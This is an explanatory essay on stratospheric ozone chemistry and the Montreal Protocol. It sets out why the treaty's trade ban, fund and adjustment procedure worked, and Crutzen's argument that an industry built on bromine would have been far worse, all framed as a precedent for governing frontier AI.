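# Ozone depletion as a governance success and as a narrow escape, and what each reading implies for AI risk

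## How CFCs destroy ozone and what happened when

Ozone depletion is the loss of ozone from the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that begins 10 to 15 kilometres above the ground. Its main cause is manufactured gases that carry chlorine or bromine to that height. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), stable compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon once used in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to restrict CFCs and halons, related compounds that contain bromine and are used mainly to put out fires. CFCs were useful and profitable, and most of the expected harm was still in the future, so the agreement is an obvious precedent for anyone asking whether governments could restrain frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. People draw quite different lessons from it depending on whether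 they see it as a governance success or a narrow escape.

On the reassuring reading, the case shows that global rules can restrict a useful technology in time. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) calls the Montreal Protocol "arguably the most successful global environmental treaty in history". *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a policy brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, calls it "proof positive" that nearly 200 countries can cooperate against a planetary threat. Atmospheric measurements support this reading so far. *Stratospheric Ozone* (Steinbrecht, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that concentrations of the ozone-depleting chlorine and bromine compounds controlled by the treaty have fallen slowly since about 2000, although full recovery of the ozone layer is still decades away.

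On the alarming reading, the world avoided a catastrophe largely by luck. *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (Salawitch, McBride and colleagues, 2023), a guide to the scientific assessment behind the treaty, describes the discovery of the most severe loss, over Antarctica, as unexpected. It also rates bromine as about 60 times as destructive as chlorine, atom for atom, so an industry built on bromine might have done the damage much sooner. The warning came from a handful of chemists, whom the Nobel Committee credited with having "contributed to our salvation from a global environmental problem", according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Dr. Mario Molina*. If the outcome depended on such accidents, it offers little assurance about the next dangerous technology.

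### The ozone layer

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule (O₃) instead of the usual two (O₂). About 90% of it is in the stratosphere, and the region where it is densest, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, is called the ozone layer. Even there, only a few thousand of every billion air molecules are ozone, according to Salawitch and colleagues.

That small amount of ozone absorbs much of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The shortest and most dangerous wavelengths, UV-C, never reach the ground. The ozone layer also absorbs most of the next band, UV-B, but some gets through, and the share rises as the layer thins. More UV-B raises people's risk of skin cancer and cataracts and weakens their immune systems. It also harms crops, other land plants and life in the water.

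Sunlight makes ozone as well as being filtered by it. Ultraviolet radiation splits an oxygen molecule into two free atoms, and each atom then joins another oxygen molecule:

O₂ + ultraviolet light → O + O

O + O₂ → O₃

Other reactions, some of them natural, constantly break ozone down. The amount overhead settles at the level where formation and breakdown balance, so a new gas that speeds up breakdown lowers that level.

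Scientists measure that amount in Dobson units, named after Gordon Dobson, the British scientist who in the 1920s built the first instrument for routine ozone monitoring. His later design measures the total ozone overhead by comparing the strength of sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. One Dobson unit is the amount of ozone that would form a layer of pure gas a hundredth of a millimetre thick at the surface. The global average is about 300 units, or 3 millimetres, and readings typically range from 200 to 500. The ozone hole is the area over Antarctica where total ozone drops below 220 units in the southern spring.

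### Why industry prized CFCs

The first CFCs date from the 1920s, when refrigerators ran on ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide. Those fluids were toxic or flammable, and leaks could kill. CFCs were neither flammable nor very toxic, withstood heat, and made energy-efficient refrigerants. DuPont sold them under the brand name Freon, which held 15% of the refrigerant market by 1938, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*.

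Other uses of CFCs soon outgrew refrigeration. The gases worked well for propelling sprays, blowing foam and, in some forms, cleaning electronic parts. Visionlearning gives annual sales of 2.3 billion CFC spray cans by 1968, and Willi and colleagues cite an estimate that the CFC industry was worth $8 billion in the United States alone by the 1960s. In 1976, cosmetic and convenience sprays, such as deodorant and hair spray, still accounted for about 58% of CFC sales. Much of the trade therefore served needs that people could meet in other ways, while refrigeration was harder to give up.

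CFCs suited nearly all of these uses because they are chemically stable. They hardly react with anything, so they do not burn, corrode pipes or poison people. For the same reason, they stay in the air for a long time.

### The hypothesis of Molina and Rowland

Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published their warning about CFCs in June 1974. Part of the chemistry was already known. A few years earlier, Paul Crutzen, who would share the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with them, had shown that natural catalysts, substances that drive a reaction and come out of it unchanged, help to destroy ozone. In his Nobel Foundation autobiography, *Mario J. Molina*, Molina recalled learning that Ralph Cicerone and Richard Stolarski had reached similar conclusions about chlorine months before. Molina and Rowland identified CFCs as a large and growing source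 of chlorine.

Molina and Rowland's argument starts with why CFCs survive in the lower atmosphere. Rain washes many gases out of the air, and others react with natural chemicals near the ground. CFCs barely dissolve in water and hardly react at all, and the sunlight that reaches the lower air lacks the short wavelengths that would break them apart, so they accumulate. Molina and Rowland calculated atmospheric lifetimes of 40 to 150 years for the two most common CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12. Salawitch and colleagues now give 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 for CFC-12, both within that range. A lifetime here is the time it takes for about 63% of a gas to disappear.

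Over those decades the molecules travel. Winds spread them through the lower atmosphere within weeks to months, and rising air in the tropics carries some of them into the stratosphere. On average a long-lived molecule goes up and comes down again several times before anything happens to it. Once it gets high enough, at 20 to 40 kilometres, it meets ultraviolet radiation that the air below has filtered out. The radiation knocks off a chlorine atom, as here with CFC-11:

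CFCl₃ + ultraviolet light → CFCl₂ + Cl

The free chlorine atom then enters a cycle of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the upper reaction the chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. This leaves ordinary oxygen and a molecule of chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then meets a free oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair off, and the chlorine is free again. Adding the two lines and cancelling whatever appears on both sides gives the net result:

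O + O₃ → 2 O₂

Chlorine is a catalyst because the cycle regenerates it. The cycle also uses up a free oxygen atom that could have formed a new ozone molecule, so it reduces ozone production as well as destroying existing ozone.

A chlorine atom destroys ozone until another gas captures it. Salawitch and colleagues say one atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules before each capture at middle and low latitudes, and many thousands over its whole time in the stratosphere. Popular accounts often give a figure of more than 100,000, which IISD takes from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Either figure is large enough to explain how a trace gas could matter so much.

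A chlorine atom stops destroying ozone when it becomes part of a less reactive compound. It may pull a hydrogen atom from methane and become hydrogen chloride (HCl), or combine with nitrogen oxides to form chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). Chemists call these two compounds reservoirs because they don't attack ozone but can release their chlorine again. The chlorine leaves the stratosphere permanently only when the air that holds it sinks back to the lower atmosphere, where the reservoir gases dissolve in rain.

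Molina and Rowland saw that the effect on ozone would lag far behind emissions, because CFCs already in the lower air would keep rising into the stratosphere after factories stopped making them. Any measured effect on ozone would probably grow for some time after it was detected, and natural recovery could take as long as the lifetimes of the gases. Willi and colleagues note that scientists at the time expected noticeable depletion only by the middle of the 21st century if emissions continued. Molina and Rowland pointed out, however, that their calculation covered only reactions between gases, since chemists knew almost nothing about what chlorine might do on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere.

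### Why the loss is worst over Antarctica

Most CFC emissions came from the Northern Hemisphere, but winds mix the gases until both hemispheres hold similar amounts. Ozone loss is deepest around the South Pole because of conditions in the Antarctic winter.

Over most of the world, the reservoir gases hold nearly all the chlorine that CFCs have released into the ozone layer. Little of it is chlorine monoxide, so the damage is limited. During the polar night, the air cools without sunlight, and a ring of strong winds around the pole, called the polar vortex, keeps milder air from mixing in. The vortex is stronger and steadier over Antarctica than over the Arctic, where mountains and contrasts between land and sea disturb it. In a typical July or August, temperatures in the Antarctic stratosphere fall as low as about −92°C.

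Below about −78°C, thin clouds of nitric acid and water form there, and at still lower temperatures, clouds of ice. The two reservoir gases react on the cloud particles and release their chlorine in active forms, raising chlorine monoxide from a small fraction of the available chlorine to more than half. The clouds also prolong the effect by removing nitric acid, the source of the nitrogen oxides that would otherwise turn chlorine monoxide back into chlorine nitrate. The largest cloud particles sink by several kilometres within days and carry the acid with them.

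All this primes the air, but rapid destruction of ozone has to wait for the Sun. When light returns in late winter it comes in at a low angle, with too little short-wave ultraviolet to supply many free oxygen atoms, so the two-reaction cycle runs slowly. Chlorine monoxide is now so plentiful, though, that it can react with itself:

ClO + ClO → (ClO)₂

(ClO)₂ + sunlight → ClOO + Cl

ClOO → Cl + O₂

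2 × (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂)

The net result is that two ozone molecules become three of ordinary oxygen:

2 O₃ → 3 O₂

Another cycle, in which chlorine monoxide reacts with bromine monoxide, adds to the loss. Early spring sunlight is strong enough to drive both cycles but too weak to split ordinary oxygen, so almost no new ozone forms to replace what is lost. Ozone can decline by 2 to 3% a day.

On 10 October 2020, balloon instruments over the South Pole measured essentially no ozone between 14 and 20 kilometres up. Minimum readings in the hole now average near 120 Dobson units in late September and early October, compared with springtime values of about 350 in the early 1970s. By mid-October the air is usually too warm for polar stratospheric clouds, and chlorine returns to its reservoir compounds. The vortex breaks up in late November or early December, and by about mid-December ozone-rich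 air from lower latitudes closes the hole until the cycle starts again the next winter.

The same reactions destroy ozone over the Arctic, but they usually destroy less of it. The Arctic stratosphere is cold enough for polar stratospheric clouds for one to four months in most winters, compared with about five months in the Antarctic, and it starts the winter with more ozone. Arctic losses can be large in a cold year, as they were in 2020, but a hole comparable to the Antarctic one does not form every spring.

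Observers had watched polar stratospheric clouds from the ground for decades, but chemists worked out how they affect chlorine only after British scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985.

### Equivalent chlorine

Bromine is much more potent than chlorine, so simply counting atoms would be misleading. Scientists use equivalent chlorine (in full, equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine), which gives bromine a heavier weight before adding it to chlorine. Salawitch and colleagues report that 3,240 parts per trillion of chlorine and 18.9 of bromine entered the stratosphere in 2020, including from natural sources. With a weight of 60, the bromine counts as about 1,130 parts per trillion, for a total of about 4,370. This sum is rough because the full measure also allows for how much of each gas has broken down by the time the air reaches a given region.

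Willi and colleagues treat equivalent chlorine as a good proxy for the extent of ozone depletion. Researchers often estimate the date of recovery as the year they expect equivalent chlorine to fall back to its 1980 level.

### Timeline

Most of the dates below come from Salawitch and colleagues. The 1920s and 1978 entries, and the months for 1985, come from Willi and colleagues.

| Date | Event |
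|---|---|
| 1920s | Chemists develop the first CFCs |
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone |
| 1977 | The UN Environment Programme adopts a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer |
| By 1978 | North America ends the use of CFCs in cosmetic and convenience sprays |
| March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole |
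| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |
| 1990 | Governments agree the London Amendment |
| 1998 | Equivalent chlorine peaks over the middle latitudes |
| 2010 | Permitted production of CFCs and halons ends worldwide, with a few very small exemptions |
| 2016 | Governments adopt the Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of CFC substitutes |

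## The case that the Montreal Protocol shows global rules can work

Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, argues that governments accepted costs to prevent a harm nobody had yet proved, then tightened their rules as the evidence improved. *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick 2005), his testimony to a US Senate committee, describes how weak the evidence looked when formal talks began in late 1986. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. Computer models predicted no global depletion for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. The few measurements of UV-B at the ground showed a decrease. British scientists had already reported the Antarctic ozone hole, but Benedick said most researchers regarded it as an anomaly that might have natural causes.

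The politics were no more promising. The European Community, then a bloc of twelve countries, led the opposition to controls, and Japan and the Soviet Union also resisted them. Billions of dollars of investment and hundreds of thousands of jobs depended on CFCs and halons. Most other governments took little interest. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early on, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution."

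Benedick thinks these obstacles make the agreement a valuable precedent. Earlier environmental treaties responded to damage that people could already see, but he calls this one "preventive action on a global scale". Benedick led one side of the talks, so he is not a neutral judge, and his claim depends on how much the ozone hole influenced the negotiators.

He also argues that the treaty helped create the technology it needed. The 1987 targets could not be met with even the best methods then available, but once companies knew the CFC market would shrink, research into substitutes became a sound investment. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for CFC substitutes in Washington. Solutions arrived sooner and cost less than forecasters had expected.

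Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who led a 1986 expedition to Antarctica to study the ozone hole, gives more of the credit to the public. In *Interview with Susan Solomon* (Drollette, 2023), she said that many Americans, unlike most Europeans, gave up CFC spray cans in the 1970s because of a forecast that ozone would fall by a few percent in a century. Solomon thinks societies deal well with environmental problems that feel personal, that people can perceive, and that have practical solutions. Ozone depletion met all three conditions. It threatened people with skin cancer, satellite images showed the hole clearly, and a roll-on deodorant worked as well as a spray.

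In 1995 the heads of the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) predicted that the defence of the ozone layer would rank as "one of the great international achievements of the century". Benedick quoted their prediction to the senators. Kofi Annan, a former UN Secretary-General, called the Montreal Protocol "perhaps the single most successful international agreement to date".

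People can accept this case and still think the danger was serious and success uncertain. Benedick told the Senate that "it was a near thing", and Solomon describes the episode as a near-miss. Both claim that governments can write rules that work even in those conditions, so the case depends heavily on how the treaty operates.

### The limits agreed in 1987

The original treaty covered five CFCs and three halons. Its text, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990), gives each chemical an ozone-depleting potential, a weighting that reflects how much ozone a given mass of it destroys. CFC-11 and CFC-12 have a weighting of 1, CFC-113 has 0.8 and halon-1301 has 10. Each year, a country multiplies its tonnage of each chemical by that chemical's weighting and adds up the results, with separate totals for CFCs and halons.

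The limits apply to each total, so a country can choose which chemicals within that total to cut. Cutting 100 tonnes of CFC-113 counted the same as cutting 80 tonnes of CFC-11, and a country could start with whichever CFC was easiest to replace. But it could not cut halons instead of CFCs.

Each country had to limit two quantities, its production and its consumption. The treaty defines the second by a formula:

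consumption = production + imports − exports

This double limit settled a dispute between the United States and the European Community. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the articles on limits, trade and developing countries for the United States, described it in an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST). The Europeans wanted to limit only production, while the Americans wanted to limit consumption. The Europeans exported about 40% of their output, so they could have met a production limit by exporting less, without reducing supply at home. Over dinner, Reinstein and a friend at the European Commission agreed that the only solution was to limit both. Neither was authorized to propose this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it.

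The limits tightened in steps, all measured against 1986:

- From July 1989, a country's CFC consumption could not exceed its 1986 level.
- From July 1993, it could not exceed 80% of that level.
- From July 1998, it could not exceed 50%.

Production limits followed the same steps but allowed an extra 10 to 15% of the 1986 level, mainly so that producers could supply developing countries. Halons were subject only to a freeze, starting in 1992. Because 1986 was already over when governments signed, most countries could not raise their baseline by increasing output. The main exception was for plants already under construction or contract.

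The last cut would happen automatically. Stopping it required a two-thirds majority of the countries voting, and that majority had to account for at least two-thirds of all the parties' consumption. Governments that wanted to delay the cut would therefore have needed a large coalition.

The treaty also ensured that early joiners would not have to act alone. It could take effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. It allowed no reservations, so no country could join while exempting itself from part of the treaty. Parties had to report their production, imports and exports every year. However, the 1987 text only committed the parties to devising a procedure for handling breaches. They adopted one in 1992, according to a timeline from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office.

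### How the trade ban changed the decision to join

A country that stayed outside the treaty could keep using cheap CFCs while others paid for substitutes. It might even attract the factories the treaty was meant to close. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, the purpose of the trade restrictions was to prevent such relocation.

Parties had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties by January 1990, a year after the treaty took effect. From 1993, developing countries inside the treaty could no longer export the chemicals to non-parties. Other parties still could, but they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their consumption. A country that made 100 tonnes and sent 20 to a non-party had to count all 100 as its own consumption.

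Rules for trade in goods were harder to settle. The parties were to draw up a list of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, within three years and then ban imports of the listed products from non-parties, though a party that objected to the list could opt out. For products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as microchips washed in CFC solvent, they promised only to study whether a ban was feasible. The parties also agreed not to offer new subsidies for exporting CFC-making equipment to non-parties.

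A non-party could escape the import bans if it met the treaty's limits anyway and reported its data. Reinstein explained that world trade rules required this exemption because they forbade discrimination between countries "where the same conditions prevail". He could recall it applying to only one country, Colombia.

Reinstein illustrated the purpose of the ban with refrigerators from South Korea, then an industrialising country that the Americans wanted to bring into the treaty. Refrigerators of the time used CFCs as the refrigerant and to blow the foam in their walls. Substitutes cost more and worked slightly less well, so the walls had to be thicker. A manufacturer that kept using CFCs could undercut American firms in their own market.

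Some made-up figures show how the ban changes the decision. Suppose a country makes two million refrigerators a year, sells half at home and exports the rest. Each one earns a profit of $20 if it contains CFCs and $12 if it contains substitutes. The country's annual profit, in millions of dollars, would then be:

| Situation | Stay outside | Join |
|---|---|---|
| No trade ban | 40 | 24 |
| Trade ban; treaty members buy half of its exports | 30 | 24 |
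| Trade ban; treaty members buy all of its exports | 20 | 24 |

Without a trade ban, a country gains more by staying outside the treaty, however many others join. A ban changes this because each new member closes another market to outsiders. In this example, joining becomes the better choice once members buy more than 80% of the country's exports. A trade ban therefore puts little pressure on outsiders until the treaty includes the largest markets. The United States, the European Community and Japan all signed on the first day, and the two-thirds rule ensured that the treaty would start large.

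Joining late offered no advantage either, because a latecomer immediately had to meet the limits that applied to the original parties at that time. Developing countries were an exception and had their own terms.

Reinstein said that everybody eventually joined and that the parties never had to impose the restrictions. This is consistent with a successful threat, but the threat's effect is hard to measure because countries had other reasons to join, and Reinstein was judging his own work. The ban would also have put less pressure on a country with a large home market. If the country in the example exported only a fifth of its refrigerators, it would make $32 million outside the treaty, even with every foreign market closed, and $24 million inside. The treaty needed something besides a threat to bring in countries like China and India.

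### Time and money for developing countries

The 1987 treaty let a developing country delay meeting each limit by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. Until then, its consumption could grow as long as it stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person. Its later cuts would be calculated from its average consumption for 1995 to 1997 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower.

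Industrialised countries accounted for about 90% of consumption in 1987, according to Reinstein. Solomon calls the grace period fair because developing countries were emitting almost nothing at the start. Reinstein adds the economic reason that rich countries had to replace factories and equipment they had already paid for, whereas most developing countries were deciding what to build next.

But the concession was risky, because a limit of 0.3 kilograms per person would have allowed a country of a billion people to consume 300,000 tonnes a year. The treaty reserved special flexibility for small producers, which it defined as those making less than a twelfth of that amount. If the most populous countries had industrialised with CFCs, inside or outside the treaty, they could have undone much of what the others achieved.

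In the 1987 text, parties promised to "facilitate" aid and subsidies for substitutes, without specifying how much or from whom. According to Smith (2010), the chief US negotiator at the 1990 London meeting, developing countries then asked why they should not have the same chance to develop with CFCs that rich countries had enjoyed, and why the countries that had caused the problem should not pay to solve it.

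In London, governments responded by creating the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay developing countries' costs of compliance. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) includes the Fund's main rules: a scale that sets each contributor's share, an executive committee, criteria for approving projects, and a list of the kinds of "incremental costs" the Fund may cover. An incremental cost is the extra expense of switching, such as refitting a refrigerator factory for a new refrigerant, not the cost of running the factory.

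Governments also added a line to the treaty's preamble stating that "the magnitude of funds necessary is predictable". This mattered to the countries that would pay, which could estimate the bill because they were committing to convert a limited set of industries away from a known list of chemicals. An interim Fund began work in 1991, and a permanent one later replaced it. Benedick calls it the first global environmental fund.

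In the refrigerator example, a grant covering the extra $8 per unit would raise the profit from joining to $40 million, as much as the country could earn outside with no ban. A large home market would then no longer be a reason to stay out. Smith regards the Fund and the longer timetable as essential to overcoming China's and India's reluctance. His testimony suggests that the trade ban alone was not enough for these two countries, although he too had helped negotiate the terms he praised.

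### Tightening the limits without new ratification

The limits set in 1987 were too weak to solve the problem. Benedick told the Senate that by 1988, studies indicated that merely stabilising chlorine and bromine in the atmosphere would make the Antarctic ozone loss permanent. Concentrations had to fall, but the treaty still allowed countries to consume half as much CFC as before indefinitely. Smith therefore credits the success to the process the treaty started rather than to the agreement itself.

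That process begins with expert panels. Starting in 1990, governments had to assess the limits at least every four years based on current science, technology and economics, after the panels had reported to them. Benedick says thousands of scientists and industry experts from dozens of countries have taken part. Their reports gave governments a shared account of what was happening to the ozone layer and which substitutes were ready, so diplomats did not have to settle those questions themselves.

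Reinstein's account shows how closely industry was involved. Government and industry experts sat together on the technology panel, and people from chemical companies sometimes sat behind him as he negotiated. In 1990, when governments were preparing to control the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane, someone suggested including the closely related 1,1,2-trichloroethane. Reinstein turned round and asked the industry people how the two differed. Within seconds they told him that the second had no effect on the ozone layer and quite different uses, though their employers might have had an interest in the answer.

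Once the experts have reported, governments can change the limits through a procedure called adjustment:

1. The secretariat circulates a proposed change at least six months before a meeting of the parties.
2. At the meeting, the parties try to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, they can vote. Under the 1987 rules, a change needed a two-thirds majority of those voting, and the countries in favour had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption.
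4. The new limit binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice.

In most treaties, a stricter commitment binds only the countries that ratify it. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed in advance that a large enough majority could tighten their limits. The consumption test in the third step gave the biggest users strong influence over the vote. In London, governments replaced it with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest, so that neither group could overrule the other.

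The procedure covers only chemicals already on the treaty's list. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it and can take much longer, as the 1993 handbook shows. Governments adjusted the limits at Copenhagen in November 1992, and the new limits bound every party from 22 September 1993. But by the end of July 1993, three years after governments agreed the London Amendment, only 65 of the more than 100 countries in the treaty had ratified it.

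Governments used the adjustment procedure twice in quick succession to bring forward the end of CFCs. The table gives the limits for developed countries from the original treaty, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I* (1990) for London and its *Annex I* (1992) for Copenhagen.

| Meeting | CFC limits as a share of the 1986 level | CFC phase-out date |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | None |
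| London, June 1990 | 50% from January 1995, 15% from January 1997 | January 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 25% from January 1994 | January 1996 |

In five years, governments replaced a plan to halve CFC use by the late 1990s with one to end it by 1996. The London agreement dropped the 20% cut due in 1993 in exchange for much deeper cuts later, so it was not stricter at every point. It committed governments to meet again in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule", which they did.

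Each revision of the rules lowered the total consumption they allowed. Between the start of 1990 and the end of 2009, the Montreal limits would have let a developed country consume a total of about 13 times its 1986 amount, and then half the 1986 amount every year indefinitely. The London limits reduced the total to about 6.5 times the 1986 amount, and the Copenhagen limits to 4.5 times, with no consumption allowed afterwards.

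Controls on halons tightened even faster. The original treaty only froze them. Governments agreed in London to phase them out by 2000, then in Copenhagen moved the date forward to January 1994, while allowing exemptions for uses they agreed were essential.

Developing countries kept their extra time to stop using CFCs and halons. *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, a summary from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives 2010 as the deadline set for them in London. By Benedick's count, a series of amendments lengthened the list of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90.

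### From 24 states to universal ratification

Most of the world's states did not attend the 1987 Montreal conference, though popular accounts sometimes describe all of them agreeing there. UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987), the official record of the conference, shows that every state received an invitation but only 55 took part, along with the European Economic Community. Six more states, including India, sent observers.

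Twenty-four states and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It had 46 signatories when the signing period closed a year later. Twenty-nine states and the Community had ratified it by the time it took effect on 1 January 1989.

China, Brazil and South Korea took part in the Montreal conference but did not sign the treaty. Reinstein is right that South Korea stayed out at first, but he remembers the Koreans as absent from Montreal, and the conference record lists them as participants. The small group that did ratify must have represented at least two-thirds of world consumption, because the treaty could not otherwise have taken effect when it did.

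The Montreal Protocol reached universal ratification 22 years after it was signed. On 16 September 2009, Timor-Leste announced that it had ratified, bringing the total to 196 parties, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Timor-Leste Makes Montreal Protocol First Global Environmental Agreement to Achieve Universal Ratification* (2009). The parties noted that the Protocol and its parent, the Vienna Convention, were the first treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General to reach universal participation. New states have since joined, bringing the number of parties to 198.

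Countries were slow to ratify the Protocol's amendments. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXI/1* records 193 parties to the London Amendment by the end of October 2009, but only 160 to the Beijing Amendment, which governments had agreed in 1999. If tighter limits on CFCs had also required ratification, some countries could have avoided them for years.

The history is in some ways more encouraging than the popular version, because governments were able to act before they had persuaded the whole world. They began with the countries that made and used most of the chemicals, gave the others reasons to follow, and strengthened the rules while membership was still growing.

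By the time the last country joined, the phase-out was almost complete. In September 2009 the UN said that 97% of all the ozone-depleting substances controlled by the treaty were no longer in use, according to Reuters' *East Timor makes UN history with ozone treaty signing* (2009). The treaty's limits do not cover feedstock, meaning controlled substances that factories use up in making other chemicals, because the amended definition of production excludes it. Emissions can also continue long after production stops, because old refrigerators and building foam leak CFCs. Solomon said in 2023 that emissions of CFCs and related substances had fallen by more than 99% since the treaty, although scientists had by then detected some illegal production.

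## The case that the world was lucky not to have used bromine

When governments met in Montreal in 1987, severe ozone loss occurred only over Antarctica and only in spring. Paul Crutzen thought the world had been lucky that the loss was not worse. He argued this in his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (Crutzen, 1995), and an edited version appears in *Paul J. Crutzen* (Crutzen and Brauch, 2016) under the heading "And Things Could Have Been Much Worse".

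Crutzen rated bromine "almost a hundred times more dangerous for ozone than chlorine", atom for atom. Chlorine is mostly held in inactive reservoir compounds, and only reactions on cold particles release it fast enough to open an ozone hole, whereas ordinary reactions between gases keep most bromine active. If the chemical industry had developed organobromine compounds (carbon compounds that contain bromine) instead of CFCs, he wrote, the world would have faced "a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and at all seasons during the 1970s".

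The timing would have made matters worse. According to Crutzen, nobody before 1974 had worried about what chlorine or bromine might do in the atmosphere. If industry had used bromine, a worldwide ozone hole would probably have opened before chemists knew enough to identify the cause or had the techniques to make the critical measurements. He concluded that "we have been extremely lucky".

Crutzen also gave a second version of the argument, in which chlorine behaves more like bromine. This version doesn't depend on which chemicals companies might have chosen to make. They sold CFCs for decades without knowing what chlorine would do in the stratosphere, so no precaution of theirs kept the damage small.

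### Lovelock's detector and other strokes of luck

People who hold the alarming reading also point to the accidents that led scientists to the problem. The best known involves James Lovelock, the British inventor of the electron capture detector. A small radioactive source in the detector supplies free electrons, which carry a steady current. CFC molecules capture electrons easily, so even a trace of CFC reduces the current. Lovelock attached the detector to a gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates an air sample into its component gases. In the early 1970s he and his colleagues found 50 parts per trillion of CFC-11 over the Atlantic.

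In his Nobel lecture, Rowland called this discovery the starting point of his work on CFCs. CFC-11 has no known natural source, and the amount in the air roughly matched the total that factories had ever made. Almost none of it was disappearing, which raised the question of where it would eventually go.

Lovelock wanted to use CFCs as tracers for studying the atmosphere, according to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, a history of the chemicals used in cooling. He was not looking for a hazard, and his 1973 paper said that the presence of CFCs "constitutes no conceivable hazard". Crutzen recalled that this sentence made him curious about what happened to the gases. Although he had already studied ozone for years, he got his first estimates of industrial CFC-11 and CFC-12 production from Lovelock's paper.

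Chance also helped publicise the danger. Before Molina and Rowland's paper came out, they sent Crutzen a copy, and he mentioned it briefly in a talk at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. He didn't know the academy had invited the press. Within days the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* ran an article that drew international attention, and representatives of the German chemical company Hoechst came to see him.

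Will Steffen and colleagues describe three more pieces of good fortune in *Global Change and the Earth System*, the book that includes *The Ozone Hole* (Crutzen, 2004). Plans for fleets of supersonic airliners, which would have released nitrogen oxides directly into the ozone layer, had already prompted research on ozone chemistry. The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone for long enough to reveal a clear trend. And few people lived where ozone loss was greatest. Crutzen thought that without the Antarctic measurements, scientists might have discovered the ozone hole much later, with a substantial risk of another hole over high northern latitudes.

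It is hard to say how much each of these accidents mattered. Cicerone and Stolarski were working on chlorine independently of Molina and Rowland, so someone would have understood its effect on ozone fairly soon. Lovelock's measurement is harder to replace, because it showed that a particular industrial gas was accumulating almost without loss. Someone else might have made it a few years later, but that delay would have mattered if the industry had been using bromine.

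### Why bromine destroys more ozone

Bromine and chlorine destroy ozone through similar cycles, but bromine spends far more of its time in the forms that do so. The inactive compounds that store it are much less stable than chlorine's, and sunlight soon breaks them apart. Depending on conditions, bromine is up to 100 times as likely as chlorine to be in an active form, according to *Reformulating the bromine alpha factor and equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC)* (Klobas, Weisenstein and colleagues, 2020).

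Bromine also makes chlorine more destructive. Bromine monoxide (BrO) reacts with chlorine monoxide and frees both halogen atoms:

BrO + ClO → Br + Cl + O₂

Br + O₃ → BrO + O₂

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

This cycle has the same net result as the Antarctic chlorine cycle and, like it, needs no free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower stratosphere, where most of the ozone is. Klobas and colleagues report that cycles involving bromine account for about as much ozone loss there as the chlorine cycles, although bromine is roughly 100 times less abundant.

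Scientists express the difference as a ratio called the bromine alpha factor:

α = ozone lost per added bromine atom ÷ ozone lost per added chlorine atom

To calculate how much more ozone a bromine atom destroys than a chlorine atom, Klobas and colleagues simulated CFC-11 and a hypothetical gas with three bromine atoms in place of its three chlorine atoms. The two gases moved through the model atmosphere and broke down in the same way, so any difference in ozone loss per atom came from the chlorine and bromine. One run added 260 parts per trillion of CFC-11, and another added 2.6 parts per trillion of the bromine gas. Each run covered 20 model years, and the researchers compared the resulting ozone with a run that had neither addition. Under 2006 atmospheric conditions, bromine destroyed a global average of 67 times as much ozone per atom as chlorine when the model used the reaction rates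 that chemists recommended in 2006, and 74 times as much when it used the rates recommended in 2015.

Updated laboratory data can therefore change the factor by about a tenth without any change in the atmosphere. The factor also varies with location and season. It falls over Antarctica in spring because polar clouds activate so much chlorine that bromine loses part of its advantage. It tends to be highest in the lower stratosphere, where little chlorine is active. Popular and scientific accounts give figures from 45 to around 100, partly because they use different models, reaction rates and regions.

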